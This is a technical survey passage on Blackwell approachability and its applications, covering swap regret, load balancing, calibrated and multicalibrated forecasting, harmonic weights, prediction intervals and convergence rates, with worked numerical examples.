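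For a general P, Anagnostides and colleagues take the convex hull of P and −P and change coordinates so that the largest ellipsoid inside it becomes the unit ball. Both lengths are then of order √n, which gives linear swap regret of order n√T. The only earlier efficient algorithm for general convex sets, by Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues in 2025, had a bound of order n⁴√T. To reach an average regret of ε, the required number of rounds falls from order n⁸/ε² to n²/ε². (The paper gives the improvement as a factor of n⁵, but these bounds imply n⁶.)

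The change of coordinates happens only once, but computing it is a limitation. Polynomial-time methods exist if P is an explicitly listed polytope, but not if the learner can only query P through an optimization procedure. The n√T bound doesn't include this computation.

The new algorithm also does not improve on the known rate for ordinary swap regret, since Blum and Mansour's √(T·n·log n) is smaller than n√T. For a hundred actions, the ratio is about 5, ignoring constants. On some other sets, n√T is the best possible order once T is at least of order n⁴. Anagnostides and colleagues prove this using actions with two parts. The adversary makes different choices attractive in the first part at different times, so the learner must either accept a large regret there or keep changing its choice. The more it changes, the more it could have gained, in hindsight, by applying a map from the first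 part to the second. In shorter games, recent methods for very high dimensions might do better.

The Euclidean distance is useful in its own right here because it also bounds the learner's exposure to manipulation, as Anagnostides and colleagues show. A single run of the algorithm therefore keeps linear swap regret low and makes the learner non-manipulable.

### Several learners without shared randomness

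The response-based approach relies on the equivalence of Blackwell's two conditions, but this equivalence can fail when several learners face one opponent. Collina and colleagues study learners who randomize independently, such as competing sellers on a marketplace whose owner tries to exploit their pricing algorithms. For these learners, the response condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for approachability, while a natural extension of the halfspace condition is still both.

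One obstacle is that the minimax theorem requires a convex set, and independent mixtures don't form one. Two learners can both play action 1 or both play action 2, but they can't average these joint actions, playing each with probability 1/2, without a shared coin.

Low swap regret for each learner separately is also no longer enough to prevent manipulation. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the whole group and keep each learner's swap regret low, but the learners must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They prove that this heavy computation is unavoidable in general. Polynomial-time algorithms that prevent joint manipulation and have no regret against fixed actions would give a fast randomized method for finding Nash equilibria, and nobody has found such a method.

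## Shared loads and calibrated forecasts

Regret and swap regret are maxima over alternatives, so the ℓ∞ distance fits them exactly. Other problems have their own measures of error, which determine the norm.

### Sharing work among machines

A company divides each day's computing work among d machines before it knows how slow each one will be. Let aᵢ be machine i's share of the work and cᵢ, between 0 and 1, its load per unit of work that day, so that the machine's load is aᵢcᵢ. After T days, the company's global cost is a norm of its average load vector. Since the norm applies only to the average, a heavy day on one machine can balance a heavy day on another. Even-Dar and colleagues introduced this problem in 2009 as regret minimization with global costs.

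The choice of norm depends on what the company cares about. If two machines have average costs of 0.9 and 0.3, the best fixed splits are as follows.

| Norm | Shares | Average loads | Busiest machine | Total load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.225, 0.225) | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| ℓ2 | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.09, 0.27) | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| ℓ1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The ℓ∞ norm is right if the machines run in parallel and the company must wait for the last one to finish. If the company pays for machine time, the total across machines matters, and the problem is ordinary regret against d fixed actions.

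The regret is the norm of the average load vector minus the smallest norm that any fixed split would have achieved. To turn this into an approachability problem, the learner records 2d numbers per round, the loads and the costs. The target set contains the pairs of loads and costs in which the norm of the loads is at most the norm that the best fixed split would achieve against those costs. This set is a convex cone, and a learner who knows the costs can reach it by playing the best split.

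*Refined approachability algorithms and application to regret minimization with global costs* measures the distance to this target by adding the ℓp norm of the load part to the ℓ∞ norm of the cost part. The regret is never larger than this distance. For every p above 1, Kwon's algorithm keeps the average regret at or below

(4/√T) · max{ d^(1/p − 1/2), √(2e·ln d) }.

For p = ∞ the first term is 1/√d, so the second is larger and the bound is 4√(2e·ln d/T). This is of order √(ln d/T), the best known rate for the busiest machine. The same bound holds for every p ≥ 2. As p decreases below 2, the first term, a power of d, eventually becomes larger than the second. For a thousand machines, this happens at about p = 1.31.

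Each term comes from one part of the steering direction. A day's loads sum to at most 1, so the load vector is short and a Euclidean regularizer suits it. For p below 2, the dual ball for the loads contains directions of Euclidean length d^(1/p − 1/2), which produces the power of d. The cost vector may have d coordinates equal to 1, so it needs a regularizer adapted to the ℓ1 norm, which produces the logarithm.

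The bound is loose near p = 1. At p = 1, exponential weights achieve regret of order √(ln d/T), whereas the formula tends to 4√(d/T). Kwon found no lower bound in the literature for any fixed cost function. The usual coin-flip argument doesn't seem to work, because it needs an adversary who can cancel the learner's influence on the outcome.

For the busiest machine, the bound also takes many rounds to become useful. A company that always splits the work evenly among d machines has no load above 1/d, so its regret is at most 1/d without any learning. This makes the bound's logarithmic dependence on d less impressive. Kwon's bound falls below 1/d only after about 87·d²·ln d rounds, which is 20,000 rounds for ten machines and 4 million for a hundred.

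### Calibration as a sum of errors

A forecaster announces a chance of rain every day. The forecasts are calibrated if, among the days given any particular forecast, it rains about as often as forecast. Here is a record of 100 days.

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Frequency of rain | Gap | Gap × share of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 12 | 30% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 40 | 18 | 45% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
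| 80% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The standard calibration error is the sum of the last column, 0.10. Averaged over all days, the forecast differed by ten percentage points from the frequency of rain on days with that same forecast.

This is an approachability problem with one coordinate for each forecast value. If the forecaster announces v with probability pᵥ, and y is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, coordinate v of the loss vector is pᵥ·(y − v). The average loss vector in the example is (0.04, −0.02, −0.04), and the target is the origin. The calibration error is the ℓ1 distance between them, so the steering directions form a cube in which each forecast value has its own weight between −1 and 1. The direction with the largest inner product with the average loss vector is (1, −1, −1).

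The halfspace oracle is easy to find by hand. In the direction (1, −1, −1), the forecaster announces 20% or 50% with equal probability, and the weighted loss is ½(y − 0.2) − ½(y − 0.5) = 0.15, whether or not it rains. In general, the forecaster finds two neighboring values where the weight changes from positive to negative and randomizes between them so that y cancels, which leaves a loss of at most half the distance between the values. If no such pair exists and the grid includes 0 and 1, forecasting one of those two values keeps the weighted loss at or below zero.

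A finer grid reduces the oracle's error but allows longer directions. With n forecast values, a direction can have length √n, while the loss vector has length at most 1. A Euclidean regularizer with a step size chosen for a known T therefore gives a calibration error of at most √(n/T) plus half the grid spacing. With eleven values from 0 to 100%, the error is at most 0.1 after 4,400 rounds. If n grows like T^(1/3), the error summed over all rounds is of order T^(2/3). Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, call this the classical rate for a single yes-or-no event and cite a 2026 result that lowers the exponent to 0.663.

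The ℓ∞ distance would measure only the largest coordinate, which is the error at a single forecast value weighted by how often that value is used. Suppose a forecaster uses 100 values equally often and is off by 50 percentage points at every one of them. The calibration error, which is the sum of the coordinates' sizes, is 0.5, but no coordinate exceeds 0.005. In general, with n forecast values, the sum can be n times the largest coordinate.

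An ℓ∞ guarantee is therefore an inefficient way to achieve calibration. To limit the sum over eleven values to 0.05, the learner would have to keep every coordinate below 0.05/11. The entropy bound with a known T requires about 299,000 rounds for that, compared with 4,400 for the ℓ1 method, ignoring grid error in both cases.

### Calibration for every group

A hospital's risk forecasts can be calibrated overall and still be too high for men and too low for women. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. Good forecasts for one group don't make up for bad forecasts for another, so it is appropriate to measure the maximum calibration error across groups.

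In the version that Lee and colleagues study, the learner sees a person's features before making the forecast. They sort the forecasts into n buckets. For each group and bucket, they average the difference between outcome and forecast over all rounds, counting a round as zero if the person is outside the group or the forecast outside the bucket. Each average must lie between −α and α. With G groups this makes 2Gn one-sided constraints, and their algorithm keeps the expected value of α at or below

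1/(rn) + 4√(ln(2Gn)/T),

where r controls how many forecast values each bucket contains. With ten buckets, the second term falls to 0.05 after about 19,000 rounds for one group and 63,000 for a thousand groups.

A learner can also compete with many other forecasters, because their number affects the bound on α only through its logarithm. Lee and colleagues add a group for each forecast that a rival might make, such as everyone to whom the rival gives a 30% risk. Calibration within these groups keeps the learner's squared error close to what the rival's would be if its calibration errors were corrected.

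The guarantee is weak for small groups because α bounds the error averaged over all rounds. If a group accounts for 2% of the rounds and α is 0.01, the forecasts for that group could be off by 50 percentage points every time. The problem from the previous example also arises within each group, since errors of α in each of n buckets can add up to αn. To control each group's calibration error, the right measure is the maximum over groups of the error summed over forecast values, which is neither an ℓ1 nor an ℓ∞ norm.

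### Approaching several targets at once

Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, give a method that suits such mixed measures. The learner takes a single action per round, which applies to all m approachability problems. Each problem has its own loss vector and set of directions, and the goal is to keep the largest of the m errors small.

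Targets that are each approachable on their own may not be approachable together. Suppose the learner chooses shares a₁ and a₂ that add up to 1. The loss in the first problem is a₁, the loss in the second is a₂, and both targets are the nonpositive numbers. The learner can solve either problem by setting that problem's share to zero, but the two average losses always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

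The learner therefore needs a stronger oracle. Given one direction for each problem and a list of weights that sum to 1, it must return an action for which the weighted sum of the m scalar losses is at most ε against every adversary action. In each round, m separate optimizers propose the directions, and exponential weights shift weight towards the problems with the largest losses so far. If Rᵢ is the regret of the optimizer for problem i and no scalar loss exceeds L in size, the error in that problem after T rounds is at most

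ε + Rᵢ/T + L·√(2·ln m/T).

Calibration within groups uses the same oracle as calibration for a single group. The weighted directions of all the groups a person belongs to add up to one direction on the forecast values, and the forecaster again mixes two neighboring values. Suppose there are a thousand groups and eleven forecast values. If we ignore the error from random sampling, every group's calibration error after T rounds, still as a share of all rounds, is at most √(11/T) + √(2·ln 1000/T) plus 0.05 for the grid. This bound falls to 0.1 after about 20,000 rounds. Controlling each group and forecast value separately with the entropy bound would take about 970,000 rounds.

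Hu and colleagues developed the method for omniprediction, in which a single forecast must serve many users who each have their own loss function. They achieve this by combining calibration with multiaccuracy, which requires forecast errors to be uncorrelated with certain functions of the features. With k possible classes, their method needs on the order of ε^−(k+1) rounds, up to a factor that depends on k. They cite a lower bound showing that the number of rounds needed to meet both conditions must grow exponentially in k.

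### Forecasting many events with harmonic weights

The exponential growth comes from the grid. A forecaster who announces the chance of rain in ten cities, in steps of ten percentage points, has 11¹⁰ possible forecasts, or about 26 billion. The ℓ1 method is impractical here because it needs a number of rounds proportional to the number of forecasts.

Fishelson and Mohri avoid the grid. They group the rounds with the same forecast vector, measure the gap between the forecast and the average outcome in any chosen norm, and add up the gaps, weighted by how often the forecaster used each vector. For several cities they use the ℓ∞ norm, so the gap for each forecast vector is its largest error in any city. When exactly one of d classes occurs, as in predicting the next word of a text, they use the ℓ1 norm.

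Their algorithm repeats two steps.

1. **Store an average.** After each round, the forecaster stores a weighted average of all past outcomes. The weights are proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on, starting with the most recent outcome.
2. **Draw a stored forecast.** In the next round, the forecaster draws one of the stored averages at random and announces it. The probabilities are proportional to the same numbers, starting with the most recently stored average.

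With a single city, the first four days might go as follows.

| Day | Forecast and probability | Outcome | Forecast stored afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any starting value | rain | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | dry | 25% |
| 3 | 25% (0.75), 100% (0.25) | rain | 78% |
| 4 | 78% (0.65), 25% (0.22), 100% (0.13) | dry | 28% |

For instance, the value of 25% after the second day is (1·0 + ⅓·1)/(1 + ⅓).

The forecast stored on day s is an average of the outcomes up to that day, with smaller weights on older outcomes. The probability that the forecaster uses it on a later day decreases with the time since day s, in nearly the same way as the weights decrease into the past. Its calibration error is therefore roughly the difference between an average of the outcomes after day s and an average of the outcomes before it.

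An adversary can make these differ at one time scale, for example by alternating dry and rainy weeks. But harmonic weights place about as much weight on outcomes two to four days away as on those four to eight or eight to sixteen days away. There are about log T such scales, so each has a share of only about 1/log T. Fishelson and Mohri prove that the adversary can't do well at all scales together, using a bound on the discrete Hilbert transform, the matrix with entries 1/(2(t − s) − 1). The average calibration error after T rounds is at most

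18γ/ln T,

where γ depends on the set of possible forecasts and on the norm.

If the forecasts fill a Euclidean unit ball and the norm is Euclidean, γ is at most π/2 in every dimension. For d cities with the ℓ∞ norm, and for d classes with the ℓ1 norm, γ is of order log d. The proof for cities replaces the maximum with an ℓq norm, with q close to ln d. The same replacement gave Hart and Mas-Colell's potentials a logarithmic dependence on the number of actions. These bounds on γ give the following numbers of rounds for an average error of ε.

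| Setting | Grid methods | Earlier methods for high dimensions | Harmonic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| d yes-or-no events, ℓ∞ | (1/ε)^O(d) | exponential in d | d^O(1/ε) |
| One of d classes, ℓ1 | (1/ε)^O(d) | d^O(log(1/ε)/ε²) | d^O(1/ε) |
| Euclidean ball, ℓ2 | (1/ε)^O(d) | exp(O(log(1/ε)/ε²)) | exp(O(1/ε)) |

For several yes-or-no events, this is the first method whose number of rounds is polynomial in d for a fixed accuracy. With all constants in the exponents set to 1 and ε = 0.1, the grid and harmonic expressions are equal at ten cities. At a hundred cities, the grid expression is 10¹⁰⁰ and the harmonic expression is 10²⁰.

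For a single event, the grid is far better. In that case γ is at most π/4, and the bound guarantees an error of 0.1 only after about 10⁶¹ rounds, compared with 4,400 for the grid. The constant 18 is probably much too large, but an error proportional to 1/ln T shrinks slowly whatever the constant. The result is important for how the number of rounds grows with d, but it is unsuitable for planning a forecasting system.

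The algorithm doesn't depend on the norm, the number of rounds or the desired accuracy, so a single run satisfies the bound for every norm, each with its own γ. Fishelson and Mohri also prove that, for any norm, other fixed weights in the same two-step scheme could improve the quantity behind the bound by at most a constant factor. However, they show that for some norms γ grows like a power of d, so the number of rounds is not always polynomial.

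Fishelson and Mohri report that GPT-6 Astra Ultra and Claude Fable 5.1 Max failed to solve even a simplified version of the problem from a detailed prompt. However, they say that Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given their idea of averaging both before and after choosing a response, helped them simplify it to harmonic weights and develop the Hilbert-transform analysis.

### From forecasts to approachability

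People want calibrated forecasts mainly because they can act on them. In Fishelson and Mohri's example, a planner earns $100 from a picnic on a dry day, loses $900 if it rains, and earns nothing by canceling. The planner should hold the picnic when the chance of rain is below 10%. If the forecasts are calibrated, a planner who follows this rule has vanishing regret against both always holding the picnic and always canceling.

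The same idea solves general approachability problems. Suppose the learner has a response rule that gives an action for each y when y is known. The learner makes calibrated forecasts of y and plays the average of its responses to those forecasts. With harmonic weights, it computes one new response per round and mixes it with the stored ones. The learner does not need a halfspace oracle or have to solve a scalar game.

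As in Dann and colleagues' reduction, the guarantee concerns the products of the learner's and the adversary's coordinates. The target is the convex hull of the products that the responses would give. Fishelson and Mohri measure the distance to it in a norm determined by the two action sets. The norm's unit ball is the convex hull of all possible product vectors and their negatives.

If a loss is linear in each action and always lies between −1 and 1, and the response rule keeps it at or below zero for every known y, then by duality the learner's average loss is at most the distance to the target in this norm. A distance of ε therefore limits the violation of all such constraints to ε, even if there are infinitely many.

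The distance is of order ψ/ln T, where ψ plays the role of γ but depends on both action sets. If both sets are cubes, or if one is a Euclidean ball, ψ is bounded by a constant, so the learner needs exp(O(1/ε)) rounds in any dimension. For cubes, a proof that used only the forecasts' calibration would give d^O(1/ε) rounds, where d is the dimension of the adversary's actions. Fishelson and Mohri remove the dependence on d by analyzing the products directly instead of bounding each forecast's error separately.

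Methods with a halfspace oracle need on the order of ln m/ε² rounds for m constraints, usually far fewer than exp(O(1/ε)). Harmonic weights are therefore useful mainly when the learner has no efficient oracle, or when other bounds depend heavily on the dimension. Swap regret with d actions isn't such a case, because the general bound gives d^O(1/ε) rounds, while Blum and Mansour's algorithm needs only about d·ln d/ε².

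### Prediction intervals

Some forecasters announce an interval instead of a probability. An electricity company might say that tomorrow's demand will be within 8 megawatts of its estimate, and want such intervals to be wrong on at most 25% of days. Shorter intervals are more useful but miss more often. Principato and Stoltz (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, treat this trade-off as a game with two losses.

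The company has a fixed record of past errors. Suppose there are nine, of 1, 2, …, 9 megawatts, and no error can exceed 12. The learner chooses a level a from 0, 0.1, …, 1, which determines the half-width of the interval. Level 0 gives 12 megawatts, level 0.1 gives 9, level 0.2 gives 8, and so on down to level 1, which gives an empty interval. The loss vector has two coordinates:

- 1 if the outcome lies outside the interval, and 0 otherwise;
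- the length of the interval.

The target is the rectangle [0, α] × [0, ℓ], where α is the permitted share of misses, here 0.25, and ℓ is some length. Principato and Stoltz use the Euclidean distance.

The target is always approachable for ℓ = 24, the length of the widest interval, because the learner can announce the widest interval on three quarters of the days and the empty interval on the rest. These intervals have the right coverage but are useless as forecasts, so a coverage guarantee alone is little evidence that forecasts are useful.

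The adversary's action reduces to one number, the smallest level at which the interval misses the outcome. If the error is 7.5 megawatts, the interval of ±8 contains the outcome but the interval of ±7, at level 0.3, doesn't, so the number is 0.3. A calibrated forecaster predicts a probability distribution for this number. The learner then chooses the highest level whose predicted chance of a miss is at most α, which gives the shortest interval that should be reliable enough.

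Principato and Stoltz prove that the share of misses is at most α in the limit, whatever the adversary does. The length depends on how the adversary behaves. If every ordering of old and new errors is equally likely, then the next error is equally likely to fall into each of the ten gaps in the record. The learner settles on level 0.2, and the average length converges to 16, which is what the standard method for such data would produce. If the adversary's choices are limited in some other way, the bound on the length adjusts to those limits, even if the learner doesn't know them.

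Against an unrestricted adversary, the bound on the length is 24, the same as for the worthless strategy. Principato and Stoltz cite a 2026 result by Srinivas that rules out any nontrivial guarantee on length in this case. They know of no earlier strategy that always has the right coverage and achieves the standard length on well-behaved data. Gibbs and Candès's original adaptive method, from 2021, adjusts the level after every hit or miss and guarantees coverage, but a later analysis under simplifying assumptions found that its intervals are too long on well-behaved data.

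The theorem holds in the limit and gives no bound on the number of rounds needed. Most of the difficulty lies in the calibrated forecaster. With 999 past errors there are a thousand possible gaps, so the forecaster has to predict one of a thousand classes, which makes a grid of forecasts infeasible.

A guarantee for a finite number of rounds would also depend on the units, because the Euclidean distance combines a share of misses with a length in megawatts. The company would have to decide how many megawatts of extra length are as bad as one more miss in a hundred.

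## Round targets and targets reached exactly

In the games so far, the norm determined how the number of rounds needed grows with the number of constraints, and the distance nearly always fell like 1/√T. Some games allow much faster convergence in every norm, because of the target's shape or because of what the learner can do. In these games, regret can also be a poor measure of how close the average is to the target.

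### A ball as the target

By treating Blackwell's algorithm as follow-the-leader, Shimkin proves that it converges at a rate of (log T)/T when the target set is a Euclidean ball.

If ūₜ lies outside S, Blackwell's next direction θₜ₊₁ minimizes the total of the optimizer's losses fₜ(θ) = h_S(θ) − ⟨θ, uₜ⟩ over the first t rounds. The minimum is −t·dₜ, where dₜ is the distance from ūₜ to S.

Now consider how much t·dₜ can grow in one round. Since θₜ was the best direction for the earlier rounds, and the oracle ensures that fₜ(θₜ) ≥ 0,

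t·dₜ − (t−1)·dₜ₋₁ ≤ −fₜ(θₜ₊₁) ≤ fₜ(θₜ) − fₜ(θₜ₊₁) ≤ D·‖θₜ − θₜ₊₁‖.

If the direction stays the same, t·dₜ doesn't grow at all. For a ball, the direction can change only slowly:

1. One new loss vector moves the average by at most B/t.
2. Projection never increases distances, so the projected point also moves by at most B/t.
3. On a sphere of radius ρ, moving from one point to another at distance x changes the outward unit vector by x/ρ.

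The direction therefore changes by at most B/(ρt), and t·dₜ grows by at most BD/(ρt). (If the average has just left the ball, t·dₜ is at most B, which is smaller than BD/ρ.) The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is at most 1 + ln T, so

dist(ū_T, S) ≤ (B·D/ρ) · (1 + ln T)/T.

Suppose the loss vectors fill the unit disk and the target is the disk of radius 0.5 with the same center. Then B = 2, D = 1.5 and the constant is 6.

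| Rounds | Standard bound, D/√T | Bound for a ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.0061 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0015 | 0.000089 |

For a target of radius 0.05, the constant is 42, and the new bound becomes smaller only after about 300,000 rounds. Shimkin's result also covers other smooth convex targets, and for these ρ is the radius of a ball that fits inside the target at every boundary point.

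Huang, Lattimore and colleagues (2017), in *Following the Leader and Fast Rates in Linear Prediction*, explain the slow turning from the optimizer's side by studying follow-the-leader on sets with a curved boundary, such as the unit ball of steering directions. If no loss vector is longer than M and the average never becomes shorter than L, the regret on the unit ball is at most (2M²/L)·(1 + ln T). The bound grows as L shrinks because a single loss vector can reverse a very short average but has little effect on the direction of a long one. When the target is a ball of radius ρ around the origin, every average outside it is longer than ρ, so we can take L = ρ. In the disk example, this gives a constant of 4 instead of 6, as long as the average stays outside the target.

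Without an adversary, follow-the-leader can do well even on sets with corners, such as the set of weight lists for the ℓ∞ distance. Huang and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, its expected regret stays bounded when the loss vectors are drawn independently from one distribution. The ℓ∞ leader's failure in an earlier section depended on an adversary that reacted to each change of direction.

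Round targets also arise when the learner can't meet all the constraints. In the overbooked clinic, the smallest reachable Euclidean distance to the orthant was 0.3. The set of points within 0.3 of the orthant has a rounded corner, and a ball of radius 0.3 fits inside it at every boundary point. Blackwell's directions are the same for this set as for the orthant, so the excess over 0.3 falls like (log T)/T. The argument fails under ℓ∞ because the enlarged orthant still has its corner.

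The fast rate applies to expected loss vectors. As Shimkin notes, if the learner draws actions at random, the error is generally of order 1/√T again. If each draw adds +1 or −1 with equal probability, the noise in the average after a million rounds is typically about 0.001, more than ten times the bound in the table.

### What goes wrong at a corner

At a corner of a polyhedron or cone, the steering direction can turn by a large angle while the projected point stays fixed. For the two-dimensional orthant, the averages (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) both project to the origin, but their steering directions are perpendicular. No ball of positive radius fits into the corner, so ρ would have to be 0 and the bound would be infinite.

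This limit comes from the problem as well as the proof. Regret against two actions is an orthant game, and coin-flip losses force an expected regret of order √T on every learner. Rounding off the corner by aiming at the set of points within ρ of the target does not help either. The total error is then at most about ρ + BD·(1 + ln T)/(ρT), and the best choice of ρ makes this bound 2√(BD·(1 + ln T)/T), which is slower than the standard rate.

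Shimkin uses a one-dimensional example to show that the follow-the-leader proof fails without smoothness. The target is the single point 0, and the losses are −1, 2, −2, 2, −2 and so on. Their running total alternates between −1 and 1, so the leader is wrong every time, as in the earlier follow-the-leader example. The optimizer loses 2 in every round after the first (given as 1 in Shimkin's paper), and its regret is about 2T.

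Yet the average is only 1/T away from the target. By the exact equation in the section on the distance formula, the distance equals the average overshoot plus the regret per round. Here the overshoot is about −2 and the regret per round is about 2, so they nearly cancel. The optimizer has high regret because the losses keep pushing the total back towards the target, which is the learner's goal.

In one dimension, Blackwell's algorithm always converges this fast. If the total is too high, the oracle's choice keeps the next loss from increasing the excess. If the total crosses to the other side, the new excess is at most D. So the distance is at most D/T, even though a point has no smooth boundary.

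To prove the standard rate for targets with corners, Shimkin adds the regularizer (λ√t/2)·‖θ‖² to the optimizer's past losses. This changes only the length β of Blackwell's direction, which the oracle ignores, so the learner's actions stay the same. The length maximizes β·t·dₜ − λ√t·β²/2, which gives

β = min(1, √t·dₜ/λ).

Near the target, the optimizer therefore outputs short vectors, which can reverse direction without moving far. In the example, dₜ = 1/t, so the optimizer's total loss is only about 4√T/λ.

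The resulting bound is 2√2·D/√T plus smaller terms, while the proof with squared distances gives D/√T. The parameter λ appears only in the proof, so the learner never has to choose it. *Refined approachability algorithms and application to regret minimization with global costs* proves the same equivalence for cones with any sequence of positive step sizes.

### When the game itself allows a fast rate

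In *Approachability, fast and slow*, Perchet and Mannor (2013) characterize convergence rates using the geometry of the target and the properties of the game. They show that some targets allow a rate of 1/T with no restriction on the adversary.

The example of a boat shows why the game matters. In each round the engine moves the boat by a vector p and the current moves it by a vector y, each of length at most 1. The loss vector is p + y, and the target is the origin, so the boat's average movement must go to zero. Blackwell's algorithm steers back towards the starting point at full power. If the boat is at a distance a of at least 1, the engine reduces the distance to a − 1 and the current can increase it to at most a. If a is less than 1, the engine may overshoot, but the new distance is at most 2. The boat therefore stays within 2 of its starting point, and its average movement over T rounds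 is at most 2/T.

Although the target has no interior, the rate is better than for a ball because the learner can match the adversary's push in every direction. In the two-action regret game, by contrast, the oracle can only make the weighted loss zero, and the adversary can still move the average perpendicular to the weight vector.

*Attainability in Repeated Games with Vector Payoffs* (2012) studies a stricter goal, in which the total loss vector, not just the average, converges to the target. The algorithm for the boat doesn't guarantee this, since it only keeps the total within a distance of 2.

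### No distance, but unavoidable regret

In some games, a learner can keep the average inside the target from the first round. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* uses such a game to show that the standard reduction to online linear optimization can make an easy problem look hard.

A fund manager divides money between K stocks and cash. The supervisors look only at the money in stocks, and for each stock i they ask how much less the fund would have lost with all of that money in stock i. With two stocks, shares p₁ and p₂ in them, and stock losses ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the loss vector is

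(p₂(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁), p₁(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)).

The target is the nonpositive orthant. A manager who holds only cash has the loss vector (0, 0) in every round, so the distance is exactly zero.

In the standard reduction, which Abernethy and colleagues introduced, an optimizer chooses weights on the constraints. The optimizer's regret bound must hold for every loss vector possible in the game, including those of a manager with half the money in each of two stocks. For such a manager, coin-flip stock losses force regret of order √T on any optimizer, or √(T·log K) with K stocks. The reduction therefore can't guarantee a distance better than order √(log K/T), whichever optimizer it uses.

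Whether the manager reaches the target exactly depends on the oracle. For weights (θ₁, θ₂) that sum to 1, holding only cash keeps the weighted loss at zero, and so does investing θ₁ in the first stock and θ₂ in the second. Both satisfy the halfspace condition, so the oracle may return either. If it always returns cash, the optimizer receives only zero vectors and has no regret. If it always returns the stock portfolio, the manager plays an ordinary experts problem and can end up at a distance of order 1/√T from a target that holding cash would have reached exactly.

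A second construction in the paper addresses the possible objection that holding cash makes the game trivial. It replaces cash with K bonds, which the supervisors compare only with one another, counting each regret at 1% of its value. The manager must now learn which bond to hold, but can keep the largest regret at order 0.01·√(T·log K) by avoiding stocks. The optimizer's problem still includes the stocks at full value, so its unavoidable regret is about 100 times larger, up to constants. Lowering the percentage makes this factor arbitrarily large.

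The reduction's regret bounds are therefore valid upper bounds on the distance, but a lower bound on the optimizer's regret does not show that the target is hard to approach.

### Regret against impossible actions

The 2024 paper also identifies a kind of regret that does preserve rates. It belongs to a family called φ-regret, which generalizes swap regret by allowing any set Φ of affine maps in place of the swap functions. The φ-regret equals

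max over φ in Φ of Σₜ ⟨pₜ − φ(pₜ), ℓₜ⟩.

A set Φ of maps φ is proper if every φ sends the learner's action set into itself, and improper if φ(p) may fall outside that set. A learner can still achieve low regret with an improper Φ if Φ is convex and every φ in it has a fixed point, a p with φ(p) = p. Playing that point makes the comparison with φ zero for all losses, so the oracle can return it.

Weighted regret gives a simple example. Suppose regret against the first, second and third of three actions has weight 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The map for the third action is φ₃(p) = 3e₃ − 2p, where e₃ puts all probability on that action. For p = (1, 0, 0) this is (−2, 0, 3), which is not a probability distribution. But if we multiply all losses by 3, the same regret compares p with the probability distributions we get by moving p a third of the way to action 1, two-thirds of the way to action 2,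 or all the way to action 3.

The paper proves that every approachability problem has a tight reduction to improper φ-regret, which means that each algorithm for one becomes an algorithm for the other with exactly the same loss. The construction enlarges the learner's action to include a constraint function, and gives each constraint u a benchmark that would have avoided the loss u(p, ℓ). The regret against this benchmark is then the total loss of constraint u. (These benchmark maps have no fixed points in general, contrary to the paper's own definition, but the halfspace condition supplies the action that a fixed point would otherwise provide.)

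This is close to a change of notation, and it doesn't make any game easier to solve. It is harder to determine when a linear change of the losses turns improper regret into a familiar kind of regret, as it does in the weighted example, and for some games no such change exists.

One of them has a natural reading in the clinic. Let p be the staff shares and ℓ the demands of three services, and let the three losses be

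p₂ℓ₁ − p₁ℓ₂, p₁ℓ₃ − p₃ℓ₁ and p₃ℓ₂ − p₂ℓ₃.

The first is positive when service 2 has more staff per unit of demand than service 1, the second when service 1 has more than service 3, and the third when service 3 has more than service 2. On a single day with positive demands, all three constraints hold only if every service has the same staffing ratio. A learner who knows the demands can achieve this, so the orthant is approachable.

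In proper φ-regret, moving probability from one action to another leaves the total at 1, so every difference p − φ(p) is perpendicular to (1, 1, 1). After a linear change of the losses, the differences must still share some nonzero perpendicular vector v. In the clinic game the differences are (p₂, −p₁, 0), (−p₃, 0, p₁) and (0, p₃, −p₂). The first is perpendicular to v for all p only if v₁ and v₂ are both zero, and the second then makes v₃ zero as well. So no linear change turns this simple approachability problem into ordinary or proper φ-regret.

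### A definition with ℓ∞ built in

These results don't compare norms, because the paper's approachability loss, the largest total over a set of constraints, contains no separate norm. When the loss is positive, it equals T times the ℓ∞ distance to the nonpositive orthant. The paper requires the set of constraint functions to be convex, but this doesn't change the loss, because the total for an average of constraints never exceeds the largest total among them.

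Other distances fit this definition through the distance formula. Each direction θ in the dual ball becomes one constraint, with loss ⟨θ, u⟩ − h_S(θ), so the norm determines which combinations of coordinates are listed and how they are scaled. For the Euclidean distance to the two-dimensional orthant, the list contains θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ for every nonnegative weight vector (θ₁, θ₂) of length at most 1. Two equal violations of 0.1 give a worst loss of about 0.141, from the constraint with both weights equal to about 0.707.

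### Gradient equilibrium

In 2025 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced gradient equilibrium, a goal for online learning that doesn't compare the learner with any alternative. In each round t the learner picks a point xₜ, and the adversary picks a function gₜ that gives a vector at each point, usually the gradient of a loss. The learner wants the average of the vectors gₜ(xₜ) to go to zero.

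Suppose an electricity company announces an upper limit for each day's demand and wants demand to exceed it on 10% of days. Let g be 0.1 on a hit, when demand stays within the limit, and −0.9 on a miss, when it doesn't. The average of g is then 0.1 minus the share of misses, which is zero when that share is 10%. Gradient descent with step size η lowers the limit by 0.1η after a hit and raises it by 0.9η after a miss. Over T days, the average of g therefore equals the first limit minus the limit set after day T, divided by ηT. If demand and the first limit both lie between 0 and 100 megawatts and η = 10, the average is at most 10.9/T in absolute value. After 1,000 days, the share of misses is within 1.1 percentage points of 10%.

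A company with a thousand districts can run this rule separately in each, and the bound on the worst district is still 10.9/T. The bound doesn't grow with the number of constraints, even logarithmically, because the company can adjust each district's limit independently.

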